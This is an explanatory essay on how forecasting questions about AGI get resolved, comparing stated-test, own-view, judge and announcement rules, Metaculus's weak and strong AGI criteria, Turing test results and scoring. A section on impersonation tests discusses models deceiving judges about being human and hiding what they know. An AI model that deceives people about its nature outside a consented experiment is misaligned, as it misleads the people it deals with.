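# Must AGI Exist Before a Forecast About It Resolves Yes? Stated Criteria and What Forecasters Believe

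## How a question about AGI gets settled

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the range of intellectual work a person can, rather than a single task such as playing chess or filtering spam. The term has no settled definition much more precise than that. Forecasting sites and betting markets still ask when AGI will arrive, and to score the forecasts or pay out the bets, someone eventually has to decide that it has arrived.

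A question about AGI can resolve yes before AGI exists, because it resolves yes when events satisfy its written rule. That rule may concern test results, a company's announcement or one person's opinion, so an AI system can satisfy it while falling well short of what most readers would call AGI. The rule may also remain unsatisfied for years after most readers would say AGI exists.

### Titles, criteria and resolvers

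A forecasting question has a title, which people see and repeat, and resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine how the question resolves. The forecasting site Metaculus likens the criteria to a legal contract that forecasters accept by taking part. Most questions also include background text, but the criteria take precedence if the two conflict. The site's checklist for question writers includes checking that the title makes no stronger or weaker claim than the criteria do.

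Two questions about AGI can have similar titles but different criteria. On Metaculus, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) had drawn about 1,800 forecasters by October 2025, with an estimate of October 2033. An older question on the site, whose title differs only by the word "weakly" before "general", had an estimate of August 2027. Much of the six-year gap comes from the criteria, since Barnett's question has harder tests, including robotics.

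The resolver is the person or body that applies the criteria and records the outcome. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can do this, and Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell authors not to reserve the power for themselves or give it to other users. For a few unusually important questions, the site appoints a "resolution council", which can be a single person. Manifold, a play-money betting site, gives authors a larger role, and they commonly settle their own questions.

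A question can also end without a yes or no. Metaculus administrators resolve a question as ambiguous when they cannot establish what happened, and annul it when the facts are clear but the question's wording does not specify how to treat them. Forecasters receive no score in either case.

### What the number on the page means

Metaculus asks each user for a probability or, for questions about dates, a probability distribution over possible dates. It then publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Users don't buy anything, and their forecasts don't count for more if they care more about the subject or spend longer on it.

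A prediction market's forecast is a price set by trading. In Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, each "yes" share pays $1 if the question resolves yes and nothing if it resolves no. In May 2026 a share traded at 14 cents, which implies a 14% chance. A trader who put the chance at 30% would value the share at 30 cents and buy it at 14, pushing the price up. Traders who stake more money move the price further. They can also sell before the question resolves, so some may be betting on what others will pay next month. Manifold works the same way but without real money. The Information reported in late 2025 that Manifold's traders gave even odds on AGI arriving before or after 2036.

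The score for a pooled forecast and the payout behind a market price both depend on what the resolver records, which is easy to forget when the forecast or price appears in a headline.

### Why AGI is harder to settle than an election

A question about AGI has no established procedure for settling it, as an election does. In an election, the law defines what counts as winning, the vote has a date, and officials certify the count. Everyone knows this procedure beforehand, and disputes happen within it.

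People define AGI in different ways. In a 2026 essay, the policy researcher Helen Toner collects competing definitions, including two from OpenAI: systems "generally smarter than humans", and "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind's definition is about matching people at most cognitive tasks, while the researcher François Chollet's is about acquiring new skills efficiently. Toner argues that these differences hardly mattered while AI was far from meeting any of the definitions. If abilities had then risen evenly, one system might have met them all at about the same time. But abilities rose very unevenly, and today's best systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Aguilera Briones (2026) similarly argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that people who say AGI is here and people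 who say it is decades off often argue from overlapping evidence, because the same system can pass one test and fail another.

No office certifies AGI either. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted from the trade press in Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). No regulator could confirm or reject the claim. The American review of new models before release is voluntary and gives no clearance, and Europe has no pre-release check, as Constantin (2026) pointed out the same day in *OpenAI rolls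 out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

A week later, the AGI Society, a learned society, examined Brockman's statement in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), along with one by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who had said that "AGI has arrived". Neither man had named a definition or a test. Researchers have no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, so the society compared Astra's results with a long list of proposals, from Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, to a set of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. Several of the abilities on such lists had not been tested directly in Astra.

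AGI may not have a single arrival date. Musser spoke to researchers that same month for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He and Peter Norvig made the same argument in 2023. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since before companies adopted the term, says a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer of the field, had been using Astra and found it fast but not creative. More benchmark results would probably not make these three agree. A question that asks when AGI will arrive still has to resolve to one date, so its writer must choose how to determine that date.

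### Four rules for deciding

Under a *stated-test rule*, a question resolves yes when an AI system passes a list of observable tests that the author wrote in advance. Barnett's question works this way.

Under an *own-view rule*, each forecaster decides whether AGI, as they understand it, has arrived. Public sites can rarely use this rule because they need one outcome for everyone, but Metaculus lets users keep private questions that they resolve themselves and do not count toward their public scores.

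Under a *judge rule*, the question's author, a moderator or a panel use their own judgment to decide how the question resolves. A Manifold user called RemNi opened *Will we get AGI before 2026?* with a loose description of a system able to do any intellectual task a human can, so somebody had to judge whether a given system fitted it. RemNi later deleted the account, leaving a moderator and the traders to work out what the description meant.

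An *announcement rule* settles a question by a public statement from a company or person named or described in the criteria. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a contract from the betting exchange Kalshi, resolves yes if any company officially announces before 2031 that it has achieved AGI.

A question can also combine rules. Manifold's *Will AI be officially recognized as ‘AGI’* requires both an official announcement from a major AI lab and general agreement among independent experts. It is a tiny market and stood at 12% in May 2026.

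### The two ways to go wrong

Whichever rule an author picks, whether AGI exists and how the question resolves are separate facts, and they can come apart in two directions.

| | The question has resolved yes | The question has not resolved yes |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI exists** | Resolution and reality agree | False no |
| **AGI does not exist** | False yes | Resolution and reality agree |

"Exists" in the table means that AGI exists by the reader's own definition, so two readers with different definitions can put the same system and resolution in different cells. The right-hand column covers questions that resolved no, are still open, or closed without an answer.

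Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* estimates the chance that Barnett's question will resolve yes for a system that isn't AGI. The market will resolve once Barnett's question does, and it will resolve yes if the market's author then finds it absurd to call the system that passed the tests AGI. The author worries that a rigid model, unable to create truly new capabilities for itself, might still pass. The market stood at 76% in April 2026. It had only seven traders, so this is little more than the opinion of a few interested people, but they thought such an outcome more likely than not.

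Some forecasters also expect a false no. When a moderator proposed settling RemNi's markets by a demanding conversation test, one trader objected that the first AGIs would come from big labs, which train their models not to deceive people, so a test that rewards passing for human would resolve "a year or two late".

### A system that does office work

The example from here on is an imaginary system that does most remote office work well. It answers correspondence, keeps accounts, drafts contracts and writes software as well as a competent employee. If asked whether it is human, it says it is an AI. It has no robot body, so it cannot stack a shelf or change a dressing.

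People can disagree about whether an AI system without a body is AGI. Someone who starts from OpenAI's phrase "most economically valuable work" might say it is, and a critic might answer that nursing, building and cooking are economically valuable too. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes a scale of AGI levels from Google DeepMind researchers that doesn't require a body. They compare a system with skilled people on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and call it "competent AGI" if it matches the middle of that group. In the researchers' view, AI had not reached that level when Todd wrote in early 2026.

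The definition behind Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* also leaves out physical skills. It comes from *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, which measures the core mental abilities of a well-educated person. The paper separates those abilities from specialized know-how with economic value, and it does not offer its measure as a direct predictor of automation. Someone who follows this definition would want to examine a system's memory and reasoning before judging whether it is AGI, even if it did office work well.

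RemNi's traders debated almost exactly this case under the name "drop-in remote worker", an AI that an employer could use in place of a human who works online. One argued that such a system could replace a programmer and still not be AGI, because it might be unable to learn quickly from experience. Another replied that software able to do most remote jobs would very likely have to learn that way. They disagreed partly about what abilities remote work requires and partly about what counts as AGI.

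People also disagree about what the system's honesty implies. In Turing's imitation game, it loses as soon as a judge asks whether it is a machine, because it says yes. Some will say that it has failed a test of human-level intelligence, others that it has shown only that it is honest.

### Calibration and scoring

Forecasters care how a question resolves because their reputations depend on it, and two ideas govern how sites keep track.

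Calibration is the match between the probabilities people state and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to a hundred events and about seventy of them occur, she is well calibrated at that level. Judging calibration takes many resolved questions, so the outcome of one question about AGI cannot show whether 70% was the right number.

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into points, and the rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best average score by reporting the probability they really believe. Some rules look sensible but aren't proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards the probability a forecaster placed on whatever happened. Under this rule, someone who believes a fair die has about a 17% chance of landing on six would score better on average by reporting 5%. Metaculus uses proper scores. A user who believes an event is 80%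 likely, and says so, gets 68 points if it happens and loses 132 if it does not, for an expected gain of about 28. If she reports 90% instead, her expected gain drops to about 22.

"Happens" in both definitions means that the resolver recorded a yes, so a proper score rewards an honest forecast of the resolution. A forecaster who expects the office system to satisfy a question's criteria does best to give that question a high probability, even if she would never call the system AGI.

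## The case for letting stated tests decide

Forecasters' scores depend on the outcome the resolver records, so they want to know beforehand what the resolver will look for. Under a stated-test rule they can know this, because the question's author has already listed the tests.

Some traders won't bet unless the tests are stated. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to resolve yes if industry experts agreed that weak AGI had arrived. One interested trader refused those terms, saying industry experts are biased, and asked the market's author for a definition instead. Another bet 500 units of play money on no, citing two requirements in a Metaculus question the author had linked: the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and a "unified system". Someone who expected AI to beat the game by December could take the other side, and neither trader would need a theory of intelligence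 to make the bet.

A written list of tests also lets strangers agree on the outcome. The best evidence comes from outside AGI. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, built software that writes forecasting questions on varied subjects and later resolves them. They estimate that about 96% of the questions were unambiguous and that the software resolved about 95% correctly. If software working from the text can usually find the right answer, people who disagree about AI should be able to as well. But a question writer who can pick any subject has an easier job than one who must write about AGI.

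Without a list of tests, the hardest thing is to stop people changing their standards once they see the result. Gary Marcus, a critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI and expects fast progress, dealt with this by writing down ten tasks. They agreed that if a panel judges that AI systems can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage breaks even only if the chance that AI systems can do eight of the tasks is about 91%.

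The bet came up again in September 2026, after Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, from a definition he had helped develop to the ten harder tasks in his bet. Marcus had agreed to those tasks in public long before GPT-6 Astra existed, so he can't have chosen them to exclude Astra, though Forrester may be right that they are too hard.

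A list of tests can also separate disagreement about what counts as AGI from disagreement about when it will arrive. The background text of Metaculus' older AGI question, reproduced by Our World in Data (2023), cites a survey in which half of AI researchers gave even odds to "high-level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth put the even-odds date at 2100 or later. The question's author hoped forecasters could narrow that range. Some of the spread probably came from researchers imagining different machines. If everyone forecasts the same four tests, they will disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve.

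### The clairvoyant test

Decision analysts have a standard check, from Ronald Howard's 1988 paper *Decision Analysis*, for whether a question is clear enough to forecast. A question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. The clairvoyant can read every future newspaper and measuring instrument but exercises no judgment.

A forecaster with a complete record of what every AI system will do in 2030 could look up whether one will explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. But she could not tell from the record whether AGI will exist by then, because somebody else would have to decide whether what those systems do counts as AGI.

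The question "Will Metaculus' administrators decide by 2030 that AGI has arrived?" also passes the check, because the clairvoyant can see what the administrators will record. But forecasters would have to predict other people's opinions. A stated-test rule should therefore meet a stricter standard, that the clairvoyant can answer from what the AI system did without looking up anyone's verdict.

Real lists don't quite meet that standard. Barnett's question requires a system to pass a Turing test that Metaculus' administrators consider well designed and to assemble a model car "satisfactorily." Both criteria require judgment. But whether a test was well designed is a much narrower question than whether a machine is intelligent, and people who disagree about intelligence might still agree about the test's design.

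### Two lists of four tests

Metaculus has two long-running questions of this kind. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, Anthony (2020) set four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily complete. Later that year, Barnett posted a harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, whose tests need only be possible for some humans.

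| | Weakly general question | General question |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation** | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | A two-hour adversarial Turing test, with text, images and audio |
| **Language and knowledge** | 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | 90% average on MMLU |
| **Problem solving** | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | 90% on interview-level APPS problems, counting one answer per problem |
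| **Acting on what it sees** | All 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Assembly of a 1:8 scale model Ferrari |

The Loebner Prize was a contest for chatbots that imitate people. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." We know from common sense that "it" is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" becomes the suitcase. On the SAT, an American college entrance exam, a math score of 600 was at the 75th percentile in 2016. The AI system's training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams. *Montezuma's Revenge* is a 1984 Atari game in which players must make many correct moves before they score, so a program that learns from its score gets little feedback. The system may use only the screen image and the standard controls.

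The harder list includes two benchmarks from work led by Dan Hendrycks, MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and APPS, which has programming problems. In the adversarial Turing test, the judges must ask difficult questions that favor the human participants and try to expose the machine. In the car task, the system gets instructions written for people and must work on its own. It doesn't need a body, because the criteria allow it to be "equipped with appropriate actuators", such as someone else's robot arms.

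Both questions also require one "unified" system. Without that clause, a developer could combine a chatbot, an exam solver, a game player and a robot controller, and pass every test with something nobody would call general. Barnett's criteria require the system to be integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on a test question, or report its progress and name objects while it builds the car. This clause is probably the hardest for the clairvoyant to judge, because if a language model passes control of the arm to a separate program and describes the movements well, she can't say whether that makes one system or two.

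The text of Barnett's question has also changed. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, which copies the question, requires at least 75% on every MMLU subject as well as a 90% average. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, which holds a copy from February 2026, requires only the average for MMLU. A system that averaged 92% but scored 70% in one subject would meet the newer wording and fail the older one, although the two questions are supposed to have the same criteria. Stated criteria can therefore still be changed, but anyone who kept a copy can show that they were.

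### A list waits for its slowest test

A question with four tests resolves according to the last one passed. If *t*₁ to *t*₄ are the dates on which a system could first pass each test, and *d* is the time before someone runs the remaining tests and reports the results, then:

yes date = max(*t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃, *t*₄) + *d*

The "unified" clause requires the same system to pass all four tests, so passes by different models cannot be combined.

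Forecasters who consider each test separately can easily overestimate the chance of a yes. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 90% chance of passing each of three tests by the end of 2030, and a 50% chance of passing the fourth. The chance of passing all four can't be more than 50%. If the tests were independent, it would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 36%. A model that improves at one test will usually improve at others, so the right number is probably between 36% and 50%.

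Adding a test to a question's criteria can delay a yes resolution but never bring it forward. Question writers who fear a false yes therefore tend to add tests, and each added test raises the chance of a false no. A system might do everything its users want from AGI while the question stays open because the system has not passed one of the tests.

In Barnett's question, the delay *d* matters less than it seems to, because the recorded date is the day somebody first described the system and its capabilities in public, even if the decision comes later. The question can resolve in three ways: somebody demonstrates the system passing all the tests, its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it could pass them, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts decides by majority vote. A committee that meets in 2032 could therefore give the question a date in 2030, if the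 system was first described then.

These provisions make the question more practical but less strict, because two of the three routes accept the word of the developers or the committee instead of a test. They still have to address the four listed abilities, so a lab would not satisfy the criteria simply by declaring that it had built AGI.

### Which tests AI systems have passed

The best-known result concerns conversation. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers. In each game, a participant acting as judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system simultaneously for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. The researchers analyzed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

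In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when it was instructed to play a shy 19-year-old who liked internet culture and used slang. When it was instructed only to convince the judge that it was human, it won 36%. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56% with the persona and 38% without. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges were not just guessing. Some judges chose ELIZA because they thought it too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, but it won only 23% of its games, well below half, so judges could usually spot a weak machine.

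The result may not satisfy either Metaculus question. Five minutes is far short of the two hours in Barnett's question, and short by the Loebner Prize's standard too. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a LessWrong forum post, the 2018 finals had four judges, each of whom questioned a bot and a person for 25 minutes in each of four rounds. A bot had to fool half the judges to win silver. The post rates winning silver as by far the hardest of the four tests on the weaker list, since judges who find a weak point can keep pressing on it.

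Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The judges who did best said something strange or tried known tricks for making a language model ignore its instructions, but few did either. GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% also shows that it could be distinguished from a person. Its messages differed from people's in ways that led judges to the wrong answer, and a judge who reversed those guesses would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen suggest next trying longer tests, expert judges and rewards for correct answers.

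Whether ordinary judges are good enough depends on what "Loebner silver" means. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* recounts that the organizers of the first Loebner contest found judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special expertise in computer science. That history would support GPT-4.5's case. But Metaculus' administrators looked at transcripts of later contests, where judges had asked the chatbots Winograd questions, and concluded that the criterion means an adversarial test with "reasonably well informed judges". Their reading is sensible, but a forecaster could not have inferred it from the criterion alone.

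The silver medal also has an arithmetical problem. A judge who can't tell a perfect imitator from a person will pick it as the human half the time. It therefore has an 11 in 16 chance of fooling at least two of four judges, and would miss the medal nearly a third of the time. Barnett dealt with this in a later question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). The test must last at least two consecutive hours. All the judges and human participants must have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails, and must try to make the AI lose. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. With five participants, it has to beat only the least convincing one. A perfect imitator would do so with any given judge five times in six, so with a reasonable number of judges it would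 almost always pass. Barnett came to regard this single test as a clearer definition of AGI than his list of four.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, takes a more generous view of the weaker list. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported that on February 14, 2026, he counted three of its four tests as met, with only the Atari game remaining: the Turing test by GPT-4.5, the Winograd test by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reported that he repeated the tally on March 10 and remarked that forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT.

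Each of his three passes is open to challenge. The Turing test has the problems already described. The Winograd criterion calls for a "robust version" of the challenge, so passing the original might not be enough. GPT-4 scored far above the 75th percentile on the SAT, but a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, and only its developer could confirm this. He also counts passes by three different models, whereas the question requires one model to pass every test. This objection may matter least, since a newer model can probably do whatever GPT-3 could, but someone would still have to show that it can.

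*Montezuma's Revenge* looks much less difficult for general systems than it once did. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* reports that Operator, OpenAI's agent for using a computer, struggled with spatial relationships in several games. Its author thought AI had met the weaker question's criteria "in spirit" in 2020 and that only this game kept the question open. GPT-6 Astra is far better at unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels in a test where the system has to work out each game's rules. It turned what it saw into compact logical rules about how the game worked. Such a system might well learn an Atari game within 100 hours, but the criteria name *Montezuma's Revenge*, so success at other games doesn't count.

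AI has further to go on Barnett's list. Leading language models passed a 90% average on MMLU in 2024. They now write programs much longer than an interview problem requires, but someone would still have to test them on APPS itself, counting only one answer per problem. Robotics is probably the biggest obstacle. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers gave several language models control of a robotic arm, simulated walking robots and a real four-legged one. Making such machines move usefully is still some way from assembling a detailed model car, as the list requires. Barnett's question was still open in November 2026, with an estimate of April 2030.

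### When nobody runs the test

A test needs someone to run it, and sponsors can disappear. The Loebner Prize ran in 2019 without judges and then ended. In September 2021, a Metaculus user still asked *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021). Five people forecast a date, and their median was July 2031. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous about a month after it opened, presumably because no contest remained to award the medal.

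The weakly general question survived because it requires a test "of the type" that would win the medal, rather than the medal itself. Such wording makes a list of criteria more durable, but someone then has to decide whether a new test is similar enough. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* drew 791 forecasters and closed with a community forecast of 60%. The site then listed it as awaiting resolution.

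A test can also go unrun because nobody with a capable system sees a reason to run it. A commenter on *Is weakly general AI already possible* suggested that if OpenAI could already build a system that met the weaker list, most of the remaining uncertainty was about when the company would find it worth doing. Another commenter was amused by the idea that a system built for text might fail only because of the Atari game. On Manifold's *AGI When?*, which depends on a high-quality Turing test, one trader asked when anyone planned to hold such a test, and another replied that there were probably no plans.

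The strongest objection to stated tests is that how a question resolves may not reflect what AI can do. A forecaster might predict AI's abilities perfectly and still lose points because no one organized the few hours of questioning that the test requires.

One decent reply is that running a test can be cheap. The university researchers Jones and Bergen offered each online worker $13.75, so the paid half of their study cost around $2,200 in participants' fees. Two hours with expert judges would cost more, but hardly enough to deter a company that wanted the publicity. Another reply is that some tests have a fixed date. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have publicly bet on whether a machine will pass a demanding Turing test by 2029, and one Manifold trader understood that Long Bets, which hosts the wager, has committed to holding a test that year. Metaculus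 forecasters have put the chance of a pass before 2030 at 85%.

Barnett's question has its own protection, since developers can state that their system would pass, and the committee can vote if they don't. The objection is therefore much stronger against questions that require a particular event, such as the award of a medal, than against those that require an ability and allow several kinds of evidence for it.

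### Honest machines and tests of impersonation

Turing tests also reward deception, as one of RemNi's traders complained. A trader on *AGI When?* sold a position partly for the same reason, calling the market "fundamentally flawed". The trader argued that resolution required somebody to organize the test and somebody to build a leading model that was "deeply misaligned", meaning willing to deceive people. The trader expected a delay of years, until less careful developers caught up with the leading labs.

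The machine may also have to hide what it can do. Steve Worswick, who created the bot that won a bronze medal at the 2018 Loebner contest, gave the example of a judge who asks for the population of Norway. An exact answer would give the bot away, while "no idea" sounds human but is neither intelligent nor useful. Jones and Bergen likewise found that judges who chose a witness as the human because it lacked some piece of knowledge were among the most accurate.

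Labs' honesty training is a smaller obstacle than the traders feared, at least on the evidence from 2025. GPT-4.5, a commercial model from a leading lab, played a 19-year-old because its instructions told it to. Barnett's definition of a Turing test also has someone instruct the AI to pretend to be human. A lab could forbid its model from deceiving customers and still let it play a part in an experiment where everyone knows that one participant is a machine. Labs may become stricter about this. But anyone can download and adjust LLaMa-3.1-405B, which also passed by Jones and Bergen's standard, and a developer could train such a model to impersonate people without a large lab's permission.

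Another trader defended the bias, arguing that Turing deliberately made his test demand more than intelligence so that no one could doubt the intelligence of a machine that passed. Such a test works well for someone who mainly wants to avoid a false yes, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know roughly when capable AI will arrive. The extra demand for mimicry can delay the resolution without measuring ability.

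### The office system under a stated-test rule

The imaginary office system would probably leave both Metaculus questions unresolved. On the weaker list, it could easily handle Winograd sentences and SAT mathematics, though its developer might not reveal how many old exams were in its training data. It would fail the Turing test because it would admit to being an AI, unless its operators could tell it to pose as a human. The businesses using it would have no reason to have it play *Montezuma's Revenge* for 100 hours. On Barnett's list, it could still qualify without a body, since someone could connect it to robot arms, but nobody would know whether it could build the car until they tried.

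Readers who think a machine that does most remote office work is AGI will say the questions should have resolved yes, but those who expect AGI to handle physical objects as well will say the questions should stay open.

A different list of criteria could give the opposite outcome. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, argues that the traditional Turing test can't reliably detect AGI. He proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which the system must do work tasks on a computer as well as a skilled person. The office system would have a good chance of passing, and a question built on Ng's test would then resolve yes, perhaps years before Barnett's. A forecaster who had read both sets of criteria could give the two questions very different dates without changing her mind about the machine.

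## The case for letting the forecaster's own view decide

An own-view rule needs no list of tests, because the forecaster decides for herself whether AGI has arrived.

People often want a forecast to use their own view of what counts as AGI. An accountant wondering whether to retrain cares about a machine that could do her job, whether or not it has explored all 24 rooms of an old Atari game. She can plan around her own estimate of how likely such a machine is by 2030. A Metaculus estimate is about four tests someone else chose, so she would still have to guess how far those tests are from what worries her.

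The rule also keeps technicalities from deciding the question. The accountant doesn't have to say yes if a narrow system happens to pass a test, or wait for a contest that has closed. As long as she judges the machine correctly, her question can't wrongly resolve yes or no, because it uses her own definition.

The independent researcher Andy Matuschak used the rule informally when GPT-4 was new. In his working notes, he called GPT-4 a "weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it handled short intellectual tasks at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager. He also noted that Metaculus had stricter criteria even for weak AGI. A question decided by his own view would have resolved yes around 2023, while Metaculus's question about weakly general AI stayed open.

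### What Hassabis and Legg mean by AGI

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg founded DeepMind together, and they still forecast different things under the same name.

In October 2026, Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, or by about 2028 or 2029. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that by AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system is trained only on what people knew up to 1911 to see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In an earlier interview, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, he also wanted consistent performance across all cognitive tasks. AI could already play Go at world-champion level, but he asked whether it could have invented the game.

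Legg forecasts something easier, "minimal AGI", which he defined on a Google DeepMind podcast as an agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". Hardly anyone can derive general relativity, so a minimal AGI could fail Hassabis's test. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expected "full AGI", which could develop scientific theories or compose symphonies, three to six years later. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reports that on November 25, 2026, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at a provisional 65%.

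Hassabis and Legg mean different things by "AGI", so a headline can make them seem to agree on a date around 2028. Hassabis's AGI is much closer to Legg's full AGI, which Legg's earlier figures put between about 2031 and 2034. Unless Legg has since shortened the gap between his 2028 date and full AGI, the two disagree by several years about when such a system will arrive.

Legg himself doesn't always use "AGI" in the minimal sense. In September 2026, he, Hassabis and James Manyika of Google launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that their opening essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature to say anyone had achieved it. If he and Greg Brockman had each kept a private question about AGI that month,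 Brockman's would have resolved yes and Legg's would have stayed open, and each outcome would have correctly reflected its forecaster's view.

The imaginary office system would divide people in the same way. Neither Hassabis nor Legg would object to its lack of a body, since both ask only for cognitive abilities. Hassabis would presumably say it isn't AGI, because nothing in its office work suggests that it could come up with relativity. Legg might say it is, but only after it had passed tests of all the cognitive tasks typical of people, and teams with full access to its inner workings had then searched for months without finding a weak point.

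These differences make it hard to pool forecasts that rest on each forecaster's own view of AGI. Averaging Hassabis's probability with Legg's would not give the probability of any particular kind of machine. Adding more forecasters would make the problem worse, because some people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, or a machine that is conscious or has a soul, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser.

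### Forecasters who grade themselves

In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, giving the easier ones about an 80% chance and the harder ones about 20%. In August, she graded them early on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026).

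| | Easier task (80%) | Verdict in August | Harder task (20%) | Verdict in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Playing games** | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' experience at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not yet |
| **Logistics** | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| **Video** | Make a four-minute video with a fairly coherent plot | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
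| **Game design** | Make a simple visual novel with two hours of play | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not yet |
| **Mathematics** | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous, but "beaten in spirit" |

She at first considered her prediction about a mathematics paper clearly beaten, because AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in a couple of months. When she said so on X, several people replied that the agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper themselves. Her prediction did include the words "write a paper", but she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics when she made it, so she decided that AI had beaten it in spirit.

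An outside resolver with only the text might well have said no and missed what Cotra meant. This case shows the own-view rule's main strength but also its main weakness, because she had to remember in August what she had meant in January, and by then she had seen the results.

Her verdict worsened her own average Brier score, on which lower is better. The average would have been 0.04 if AI had done all five easier tasks and none of the harder ones, and counting the paper as done raises it to 0.10. She also asked two AI models, Fable and Sol, for second opinions. Their answers differed on the birthday party. Fable's answer was that an AI had probably organized one without anyone documenting it, and Sol's was that probably none had. She leaned toward Sol's answer but left the prediction as unclear. She published her reasons, so readers can check all of this.

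In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) also publicly graded forecasts he had made in March 2025 and ruled against himself, finding that they had underestimated the pace of AI progress.

Manifold users can bet on how a forecaster will grade his own predictions. Rob Toews publishes ten AI predictions a year in Forbes and later reviews how they turned out. One Manifold user opens a market on each prediction and resolves it to whatever Toews decides, "even if I or others disagree with his decision". Because the user has no say in the outcome, the user may also bet. For 2025, Toews predicted that an AI system would pass a Turing test for speech. Manifold's *An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech* resolved no that December, which under the market's rule means Toews had marked his own prediction wrong.

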